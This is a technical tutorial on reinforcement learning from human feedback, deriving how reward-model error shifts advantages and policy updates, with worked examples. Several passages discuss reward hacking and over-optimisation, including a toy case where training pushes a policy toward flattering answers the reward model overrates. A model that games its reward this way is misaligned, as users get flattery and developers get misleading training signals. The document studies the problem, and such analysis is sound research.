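# Policy improvement under learned reward models: the gap between surrogate and true advantage

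## Rewards, advantages and learned reward models

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the score. A chatbot's answer has no such score for helpfulness or tact, so developers fit a separate model to human judgements and use its output as the reward.

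The output of that model is a surrogate reward, written r̂ (many papers call it the proxy reward). It stands in for the true reward r, which expresses what people want but is usually not observed. The difference e = r̂ − r is the reward error. Most training algorithms for language models use the reward indirectly, through the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. The surrogate advantage is computed with r̂ and the true advantage with r. The advantage gap is the surrogate advantage minus the true advantage.

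### States, returns and advantages

A state $s$ is the situation the system is in, and an action $a$ is something it can do there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action the environment pays a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

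$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The usual goal is a policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi)$.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates these ideas with a column of five cells. The system starts in one of the three middle cells and can move up or down. The episode ends when it enters either end cell, and only entering the bottom one gives a reward, which is 1. From the centre cell, moving straight down earns the reward on the second step, for a return of $\gamma$. Moving up first and then heading down earns it on the fourth step, for a return of $\gamma^3$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these returns are 0.9 and 0.729, so the shorter path has the higher return. With $\gamma = 1$, both returns are 1, so neither path is preferred.

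Three functions describe how good a policy is from a given point on. The state value is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy. The action value is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards. The advantage is their difference:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a],$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

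Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over everything random. Since $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the policy's own actions, the advantage averages to zero in every state. As an example, take a policy that moves up or down with equal probability in Murphy's column, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Cell | V | Q(up) | Q(down) | A(up) | A(down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.170 | 0 | 0.340 | −0.170 | +0.170 |
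| Centre | 0.378 | 0.153 | 0.603 | −0.225 | +0.225 |
| Lower | 0.670 | 0.340 | 1 | −0.330 | +0.330 |

Moving up from the lower cell has a higher action value (0.340) than moving up from the centre (0.153) but a lower advantage, because the advantage compares an action only with the alternatives in the same state. It does not measure how good the state itself is.

The last basic quantity is the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state and action:

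$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. A random walk from the centre cell has an occupancy of 0.168 in the centre and 0.076 in each neighbouring cell, and the remaining 0.68 or so falls after the episode has ended. The expected return is the reward averaged over this measure and divided by $1-\gamma$. The only rewarded move is down from the lower cell, and it has half that cell's occupancy, or 0.0378. Dividing by 0.1 gives 0.378, which is the centre cell's value in the table. A reward error therefore affects the policy's expected return only where its occupancy measure is above zero, and the measure changes with the policy.

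### The policy gradient

Let $\theta$ be the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. For any action, the vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ points in the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. Policy-gradient methods sum these vectors over sampled actions, weighting each by a score for how well the action did.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the full derivation, which is short. The expected return is the sum, over trajectories (sequences of states and actions), of each trajectory's probability times its return. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum is also an average over trajectories, which sampling can estimate. The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum of terms for the starting state, the environment's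 transitions and the policy's choices. Only the terms for the policy's choices depend on $\theta$, so the other terms have zero gradient.

At this point the weight on every direction is the return of the whole trajectory. Two changes leave the expected gradient as it was. Rewards that came before an action can go, because the action had no influence on them. Any number that depends only on the state can also be subtracted from the weight, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own actions. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ turns the weight into the advantage:

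$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^\pi}\left[ A^\pi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right].$$

Suppose a single parameter sets the probability of moving down from the centre cell through a logistic function, and that probability is currently one half. The derivative of the sampled action's log-probability with respect to the parameter is +0.5 for down and −0.5 for up. Multiplying by the advantages (+0.225 for down and −0.225 for up) gives +0.1125 in both cases, so every visit to the centre cell makes moving down more likely, whichever action the policy sampled.

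The reward appears in this formula only inside $A^\pi$. For at least that one step, replacing $r$ with $r̂$ changes only the weights, and the directions and the visited states stay the same.

### Fitting a reward model to preferences

People find it hard to give an answer a consistent numerical score and much easier to say which of two answers they prefer. The standard way to get from such comparisons to a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Its assumption is that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

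$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left( r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) \right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. To fit the reward model, developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and minimise the loss

$$L(r̂) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\left[ \log \sigma\left( r̂(x,y_w) - r̂(x,y_l) \right) \right],$$

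where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one. If the model puts the preferred answer one point ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.31. One point behind, it is 1.31. Lambert reports that developers most often make a single pass over the comparisons, since more passes tend to overfit.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can therefore identify only relative rewards, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the fit. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, is also relative. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. It doesn't reflect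 the size of the differences, and its value depends on which pairs are tested.

### The three steps of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits and uses this reward model in a three-step procedure. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example prompts and good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then sample pairs of answers, collect human preferences between them and fit the reward model. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model to score its answers. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed, Lambert gives rough sizes of 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models heavily on tasks such as mathematics and coding where a program can check the answer,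 and they often don't use a learned reward model for these tasks.

In the standard version, the pairs that annotators compare come from the supervised fine-tuned model. That model therefore determines the data distribution, the range of prompts and answers on which the reward model has seen any evidence. It normally serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ too, and the final step penalises the trained policy for leaving it:

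$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r̂(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[ \mathrm{KL}\left( \pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \right) \right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers drawn from $\pi$, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two policies agree. An answer twice as likely under $\pi$ as under the reference contributes a term of 0.69 to the average, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how much this lowers the reward. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the answers on which the reward model trained. Lambert notes that many developers have dropped it for reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

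### One action per prompt, or one per token

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The modeller can treat either each token or the whole answer as the "action", and *CPGD* (2025) presents both formulations.

If the whole answer is one action, the prompt is the only state and the episode ends after one step. This is a contextual bandit, named after a row of slot machines from which a gambler picks one arm. There is no future to account for, so the action value is just the reward, and the advantage is the reward minus the prompt's average:

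$$A^\pi(x,y) = r̂(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r̂(x,y') \right].$$

If a policy gives four equally likely answers to a prompt, with scores 1, 2, 2 and 3, their advantages are −1, 0, 0 and +1. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt doesn't change these advantages, so the constant that Bradley–Terry leaves undetermined doesn't affect them.

If each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The transition is trivial, since the chosen token joins the end of the text. The reward model typically scores only the finished answer, so (setting the KL penalty aside and taking $\gamma = 1$, as most implementations do) a token before the last earns no reward of its own. Its advantage is the change in the expected final score:

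$$A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t).$$

Suppose the prompt's average score is 2. The first token raises the expected score to 2.5, the second lowers it to 1.5, and the third completes an answer that scores 3. The token advantages are +0.5, −1 and +1.5. The intermediate values cancel, so the advantages add up to +1, which is the advantage of the whole answer in the bandit view. When the only reward comes at the end, the two views give the whole answer the same advantage but divide the credit within it differently.

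Researchers disagree about whether it is worth treating each token as a separate action. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that this is unnecessary for RLHF because the transitions are deterministic and the score arrives only at the end, so the problem reduces to a bandit. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that the bandit view misses the step-by-step way a language model generates text, and it models rewards for each token. The bandit argument is strongest when the model gives a single answer to a single prompt. An agent that runs code or searches the web receives text it did not write, so its transitions are not deterministic, and its choices affect what it reads next.

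The choice also affects what can go wrong when the policy changes. In the bandit view, the states are prompts from a fixed dataset, so training changes only the answers. In the token view, each state includes the tokens the policy has already generated, so training changes which states the policy reaches as well as the actions it takes.

### Two meanings of "surrogate"

The word "surrogate" has two unrelated uses in this literature, one of which refers to the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the learned reward as "a kind of surrogate function for the true reward function", and adds that researchers tacitly assume both rewards lead to the same optimal policy.

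The other refers to a device for making policy updates. Trust-region methods, which limit how far a policy can move in one update, collect data with an old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and then improve a new one against that data. They maximise a surrogate objective, which in its simplest form is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^{\pi_{\text{old}}}}\left[ \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\, A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a) \right].$$

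The ratio corrects for the new policy choosing different actions, but the states still come from the old policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common algorithm in early RLHF, uses a version of the surrogate objective that stops rewarding changes once the ratio has moved too far from 1.

RLHF with PPO has two separate sources of error. One is the surrogate objective, which would be an approximation even if it used the true reward. The other is the surrogate reward, which would be wrong even if no update reused old data. The two terms are easy to confuse, and Liu and colleagues, for instance, call the learned reward itself a "surrogate objective".

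### Experiments with a gold reward model

Nobody observes the true reward, so nobody can directly measure a deployed model's reward error. Having people score enough answers at every stage of training is possible in principle but expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a small model while tracking the gold score. Because comparisons determine only relative scores, they shifted each model's scores after the runs so that the starting policy averaged zero. The gold score at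 first rose with the surrogate score, then fell under heavy optimisation.

The set-up has become standard. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and surrogates of 0.6 to 4 billion, with up to 300,000 comparisons. They also ran a version with noisy labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, about a third of which differed from the noiseless labels. The noisy labels are probably closer to real annotation than the perfectly consistent ones used in 2022. However, they selected or reweighted answers sampled from a fixed model rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning, and they left tests with policy training and human preferences to later work.

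The limit of all such experiments is that the gold model is itself a learned reward model, with errors of its own. Writing $r_{\text{gold}}$ for its score, the full reward error splits into two parts:

$$r̂ - r = (r̂ - r_{\text{gold}}) + (r_{\text{gold}} - r).$$

The experiments measure the gap between the surrogate and the gold model, and define the gap between the gold model and human intent to be zero. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They give the example of a labeller who picks an answer that only appears to match what they wanted. A gold model trained on human labels could learn that error and pass it on to every surrogate. They also warn that reward models correlate with one another, so results from the synthetic setting might not carry over to real human feedback. If a surrogate shares its gold model's errors, the measured gap will be smaller than the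 gap between the surrogate and what people want. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and their surrogates from different model families, which may weaken that correlation but doesn't bring the gold model closer to human intent.

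## The gap is the advantage function of the reward error

Training uses the reward only through the advantage, so a reward error $e = r̂ - r$ affects a policy update only as far as it changes the advantage. The gap between the surrogate and true advantages is the advantage function the same policy would have if $e$ were the reward.

### Values are linear in the reward

Write $Q^\pi_r$, $V^\pi_r$ and $A^\pi_r$ for the action value, state value and advantage of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and use the same notation for $r̂$ and $e$. For a fixed policy, replacing $r$ with $r̂$ changes the rewards along each trajectory but not the trajectory's probability. Since $r̂ = r + e$ at every step,

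$$Q^\pi_{r̂}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \left( r(s_t,a_t) + e(s_t,a_t) \right) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, a_0 = a\right] = Q^\pi_r(s,a) + Q^\pi_e(s,a).$$

Averaging over the policy's actions gives $V^\pi_{r̂} = V^\pi_r + V^\pi_e$, and subtracting one equation from the other gives the identity:

$$A^\pi_{r̂}(s,a) = A^\pi_r(s,a) + A^\pi_e(s,a).$$

The last term is the advantage gap. When the whole answer is one action, it is the error on that answer minus the policy's average error on the prompt:

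$$A^\pi_e(x,y) = e(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ e(x,y') \right].$$

In the earlier example, four equally likely answers have surrogate scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3. If the last answer's true reward is 1 and the other scores are correct, the errors are 0, 0, 0 and 2. Subtracting their average of 0.5 gives gaps of −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +1.5. The true advantages are −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, whereas the surrogate advantages are −1, 0, 0 and +1. The two middle answers have a surrogate advantage of 0 instead of +0.5, even though the reward model scored them correctly, because the error on the fourth answer raised the average score.

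### A two-action example

In problems with several steps, the gap can be large at a decision where the reward model makes no error at all. Suppose a policy has two actions in its starting state and picks each half the time, with $\gamma = 0.9$. One action ends the episode with a reward of 1. The other pays 0 and leads to a state that pays 0.1 per step for ever, which is worth $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$ on arrival and 0.9 one step earlier. Ending is slightly better. Now let the reward model score the endless state 0.13 per step and get everything else right:

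| Reward | Q(end) | Q(continue) | V | A(end) | A(continue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, $r$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Error, $e$ | 0 | 0.27 | 0.135 | −0.135 | +0.135 |
| Surrogate, $r̂$ | 1 | 1.17 | 1.085 | −0.085 | +0.085 |

The advantages have changed sign, so an update based on them makes the worse action more likely. The largest reward error is 0.03, but the gap is 4.5 times that. A smaller error would also have changed the signs, since any score above about 0.111 for the endless state makes continuing look better.

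The reward model also ranks all three rewards correctly, with the 1 for ending first, then the endless state, then 0, so it would score perfectly on a test that compared single steps. Comparing whole trajectories would reveal the error, because the true returns are 1 and 0.9 while the surrogate returns are 1 and 1.17.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage* that flipped signs of this kind often cause reward hacking, in which the surrogate reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. They note that the sign of an answer's advantage determines whether its own term in the update raises or lowers its probability.

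### How distant errors reach early decisions

Writing the gap out step by step shows where the 0.135 came from:

$$A^\pi_e(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Big( \mathbb{E}_\pi[e_t \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[e_t \mid s_0 = s] \Big),$$

where $e_t$ is the reward error at step $t$. An error $t$ steps away counts to the extent that the present action changes the chance of meeting it, and discounting shrinks it by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error 20 steps away keeps 12% of its weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it keeps 82%, and with $\gamma = 1$, the usual choice for language models, it keeps all of it.

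When a reward model scores only finished answers, the gap for a token is the amount by which that token changes the expected error in the final score. Suppose a reward model scores answers with bulleted lists one point too high, and the policy writes lists in 20% of its answers to some prompt. If an opening phrase raises the chance of a list to 70%, that phrase has a gap of +0.5, although there is nothing wrong with the phrase. If the list then appears, the gaps of the remaining tokens add up to +0.3. The total of +0.8 is the error on the finished answer (1) minus the average error for the prompt (0.2).

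*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) uses the same dependence on later steps to bound the error in a policy's value. The bound is the discounted sum of the average absolute reward errors at each later step, on the states the policy visits, with further terms for a learned model of the environment. Because it uses absolute values, the bound holds whether the errors are positive or negative, but it ignores the way some errors cancel through the subtraction in the formula above.

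### Which errors cancel

When each answer gets one score, a reward error that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the advantage, however large it is. The constant that Bradley–Terry leaves undetermined cancels in the same way.

With several steps, an error that depends only on the state generally doesn't cancel. The error at the current state cancels because every action there receives it, but actions also determine which states come next. In the two-action example, the error was at a state where the policy had no choice to make, and it distorted the earlier decision whether to go there.

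A constant error of $c$ on every step cancels if the process never ends, because every action's value then rises by the same $c/(1-\gamma)$. It also cancels if all episodes have the same length. It doesn't cancel if an action can end the episode, because the constant is added more times in a longer episode. In the example, if we correct the reward in the endless state to 0.1 and instead add 0.03 to every reward, including the reward for ending, then ending is worth 1.03 and continuing 1.20. The surrogate advantages are −0.085 and +0.085, the same as with the error in one state.

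This problem arises in language models whenever the reward is given token by token. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, built such a reward from the log-probabilities that a fine-tuned model assigns to tokens. A log-probability is never positive, so each further token either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. They show that maximising the plain sum favours stopping immediately wherever the end-of-text token is the most likely. They fixed this by subtracting the log-probabilities of a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning, which gives a reward that can be positive or negative. Giving a single score to the finished answer avoids the problem, because a constant is then added only once, whatever the answer's length.

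Some errors that vary from step to step also have a zero advantage function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) identifies them all: potential-based shaping terms, and changes that move reward between the possible next states without altering its average.

### The worst case

Suppose nothing is known about the error except that $|e| \le \varepsilon$ everywhere. A discounted sum of errors can't exceed $\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in size. This limit applies to $Q^\pi_e$ and to $V^\pi_e$, and the two may have opposite signs, so

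$$\left| A^\pi_{r̂}(s,a) - A^\pi_r(s,a) \right| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The constant in this bound cannot be made smaller in general. Suppose a policy takes one action 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and each action leads to its own infinite sequence of states. If the reward model is $\varepsilon$ too low everywhere on the common path and $\varepsilon$ too high everywhere on the rare one, the gap for the rare action is 99% of the bound.

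In the two-action example, the bound is $2 \times 0.03/0.1 = 0.6$, but the actual gap is 0.135. The error has only one sign, which halves the bound to 0.3. It also starts one step after the decision, so discounting reduces the bound to 0.27. Finally, the policy already continues half the time, so its average includes half of the error, and subtracting that average leaves 0.135.

With one score per answer and no discounting, a reward error of at most $\varepsilon$ puts the advantage off by at most $2\varepsilon$, for each token as well as for the whole answer. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) gives the limit for advantages in PPO as $\varepsilon$, which leaves out the error in the average reward. If a reward model scores one of four equally likely answers a point too high and the other three a point too low, the first answer's advantage is 1.5 points too high.

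Both the identity and this bound compare two rewards under the same policy. They don't carry over when we compare the best policy for $r$ with the best policy for $r̂$, because maximising is not linear. In the example, the best return is 1 under the true reward and 1.17 under the surrogate. The difference is 0.17, but the return of $e$ is 0 for always ending and 0.27 for always continuing. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) proves that optimal values still differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.3 here.

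### The performance difference lemma

An advantage concerns a single departure from the current policy, followed by a return to it. A training run changes the policy for good, so the single-step advantages have to be connected to the change in the whole return. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the connection. For any two policies with the same starting distribution,

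$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^{\pi'}}\left[ A^\pi(s,a) \right].$$

The new policy's improvement over the old policy is the old policy's advantage, averaged over the states and actions of the new policy. This holds even if the two policies are not close.

The proof in Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, takes only a few lines. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

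$$A^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t) \mid s_t, a_t \right].$$

Follow the new policy from the start, multiply the advantage at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, and add up:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \left( \gamma^{t+1} V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t V^\pi(s_t) \right)\right].$$

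The first sum on the right is $J(\pi')$. The second telescopes to $-V^\pi(s_0)$, because each later state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounted final term goes to zero since the values are bounded. Both policies start from the same distribution, so the average of $-V^\pi(s_0)$ is $-J(\pi)$, and the right-hand side is $J(\pi') - J(\pi)$. Rewriting the discounted sum on the left as an average over the occupancy measure introduces the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ and completes the proof.

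In the example, a new policy that always continues spends 0.1 of its discounted time in the starting state and the rest in the endless state, where the advantage is zero because only one action is available. The lemma gives a change in return of $10 \times 0.1 \times (-0.05) = -0.05$, which matches the fall in true return from 0.95 to 0.9.

Schulman and colleagues infer from the lemma that the return can't fall if the new policy's actions have an average advantage of zero or more in every state. The lemma holds for any reward, so an algorithm that checks this condition with surrogate advantages guarantees only that the surrogate return won't fall. In the example, the policy of always continuing passes this check.

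### True improvement and surrogate improvement

Apply the lemma to $r̂$ and to $r$, with the same two policies, and subtract. The right-hand sides differ by the average of the advantage gap over the new policy's occupancy measure. By the lemma once more, with $e$ as the reward, that average is the change in the return of $e$. Hence

$$\underbrace{J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi)}_{\text{true improvement}} = \underbrace{J_{r̂}(\pi') - J_{r̂}(\pi)}_{\text{surrogate improvement}} - \underbrace{\left( J_e(\pi') - J_e(\pi) \right)}_{\text{change in the return of } e}.$$

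This holds exactly for updates of any size. In the example, switching to always continuing raises the surrogate return by 0.085 and the return of $e$ by 0.135, so the true return falls by the difference, 0.05.

Li and colleagues reach the same relation more directly, from the fact that a return is a reward summed over an occupancy measure. In the notation used here, their version of the last term is

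$$J_e(\pi') - J_e(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \left( d^{\pi'}(s,a) - d^\pi(s,a) \right) e(s,a).$$

They use it to guarantee that, for answers of at most $H$ tokens and without discounting, the true improvement is at least the surrogate improvement minus $2H\varepsilon$. They conclude that a gain in the surrogate return is safe once the surrogate is accurate enough, but the required accuracy is very high. Their own experiments allowed up to 1,024 tokens per answer, and at that length an error of 0.01 per token means subtracting about 20 from the surrogate gain. The deduction is so large because it covers the worst case, in which the two policies have no states in common and the error in each state has the worst possible sign. A small update leaves most of the occupancy measure unchanged, so the sum above is correspondingly smaller.

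The relation also bounds the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward perfectly. Let $\pi$ be the best policy for $r$ and $\pi'$ the best one for $r̂$. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ can't lower the surrogate return, so the true loss is at most the rise in the return of $e$, which is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* derive a more general bound that also covers errors in the model of the environment. In the example, the bound is 0.6 and the actual loss is 0.1, since the best true return is 1 and always continuing earns 0.9.

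### Why the size of an error is a poor guide to its harm

The true and surrogate improvements differ only by the change in the return of $e$, so a large error can be harmless. If a reward model adds 5 points to every answer to a prompt, the return of $e$ is 5 both before and after the update, and the true improvement equals the surrogate improvement.

Now suppose the reward model's only error is to score flattering answers 1 point too high. Ordinary answers have a true reward of 0 and flattering ones −0.5, so their surrogate scores are 0 and +0.5. At the start, 1% of the policy's answers are flattering, and the average error is 0.01. Training then raises the share to 90%. The surrogate return rises by 0.445 and the return of $e$ by 0.89, so the true return falls by 0.445, even though the initial average error was 500 times smaller than the constant one.

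Since $J_{r̂} = J_r + J_e$, an algorithm that maximises the surrogate return gains as much from a point of reward error as from a point of true reward. Optimisation therefore tends to move the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates, which increases the average error in a way that measurement noise would not. If the new policy instead moves towards answers that the reward model underrates, the return of $e$ falls and the true improvement is larger than the surrogate one.

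This makes the average size of the error an unreliable warning, even when it is measured on the policy's own behaviour. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures misalignment as the average of $|r̂ - r|$ over the states and actions that the policy visits. Because this average follows the policy, it captures the growth of the flattery error from 0.01 to 0.9. But it is 5 throughout for the harmless constant error, so it ranks the two reward models in the wrong order. An average over the training data also has a coverage problem, since it limits the error after an update only as far as the data cover what the new policy does.

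The relation also explains a result from the gold-model experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. When the gold score fell while the surrogate score was still rising, the return of the measured error must have been growing faster than the surrogate score.

A policy can exploit a reward error only if training leads it to the outputs where the error occurs, and very rare outputs contribute little to the gradient. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied two training runs whose rewards differ only on a set of outputs that are improbable at the start. They proved that the two policies stay close for a given training time if the set's initial probability is low enough. The proof assumes a simple setting, with a single prompt, exact gradients and a softmax policy whose scores are linear in fixed features. The threshold is very strict because it falls exponentially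 with training time. For features of length at most 1, a largest reward error of 1 and one unit of training time, keeping the policies within 0.01 of each other in total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) requires an initial probability below about one in a million. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so errors on somewhat more common outputs may also be harmless, but the theorem does not rule out harm from an error like the flattery one, which starts at 1%.

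## What the gap does to a policy update

For an update of any size, the true improvement equals the surrogate improvement minus the change in the return of $e$. For a small update, the true return rises if the true and surrogate advantages have positive covariance under the current policy, and falls if the covariance is negative. Since both advantages average to zero, their covariance is the average of their product.

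### The covariance condition

Suppose first that the whole answer is one action. Consider an update that multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its surrogate advantage, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one:

$$\pi_\eta(y) \propto \pi(y)\, e^{\eta A^\pi_{r̂}(y)}.$$

For a small step size $\eta$, each probability changes by about $\eta\, \pi(y) A^\pi_{r̂}(y)$. The true return is the sum of the true rewards weighted by the probabilities, so its initial rate of change is

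$$\frac{d J_r}{d\eta}\Big|_{\eta=0} = \sum_y \pi(y)\, A^\pi_{r̂}(y)\, r(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ A^\pi_{r̂}(y)\, A^\pi_r(y) \right] = \mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r̂, r).$$

The second equality holds because the surrogate advantage averages to zero, so subtracting the average true reward from $r(y)$ doesn't change the sum. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same kind of identity to describe when the surrogate value keeps rising while the true value stalls or falls.

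Setting $r = r̂$ in the formula shows that the surrogate return rises at a rate equal to the variance of $r̂$, which can't be negative. A small step with a negative covariance therefore raises the surrogate return and lowers the true one, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) takes as the sign of over-optimisation. The same paper warns that the difference between the two returns depends on the surrogate's units and offset. Adding a constant to $r̂$ or multiplying it by a positive number, however, does not change the sign of the covariance.

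Substituting $r̂ = r + e$ shows how large an error has to be to do harm:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r̂, r) = \mathrm{Var}_\pi(r) + \mathrm{Cov}_\pi(e, r).$$

The first term is the rate that the true reward would give. An error uncorrelated with the true reward doesn't change this rate. The update lowers the true return only if the reward model overrates bad answers, or underrates good ones, strongly enough to outweigh the variance of the true reward.

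With several steps, the same calculation applies at every state, and the rate is the average covariance over the states the policy visits, divided by $1-\gamma$. In the earlier two-action example, the advantages at the starting state are ±0.05 under the true reward and ∓0.085 under the surrogate, so their covariance is −0.00425. The starting state has a tenth of the occupancy and $1-\gamma$ is also a tenth, so the true return initially falls at a rate of 0.00425.

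### Four equally likely answers

Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt with equal probability, and the reward model badly overrates the worst of them:

| Answer | $r$ | $r̂$ | True advantage | Surrogate advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | +0.55 | +0.20 | +0.110 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.50 | +0.125 |
| D | 0 | 0.9 | −0.45 | +0.30 | −0.135 |

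The average product is +0.025, so a small step improves the true return even though it makes the worst answer more likely. The gain comes from A, which becomes more likely, and C, which becomes less likely. Larger steps have a different result:

| $\eta$ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | P(D) | Surrogate return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.600 | 0.450 |
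| 1 | 0.292 | 0.239 | 0.145 | 0.323 | 0.683 | 0.465 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.121 | 0.010 | 0.541 | 0.823 | 0.403 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.879 | 0.887 | 0.120 |

The true return peaks at about 0.466 near $\eta = 1.3$ and has fallen below its starting value by $\eta = 3$. The rewards stay fixed, but the covariance changes with the policy. By $\eta = 5$ the policy almost never gives answer C, so avoiding it further gains little. Most of the probability is on A and D, which the reward model ranks in the wrong order, and the covariance has fallen to −0.025.

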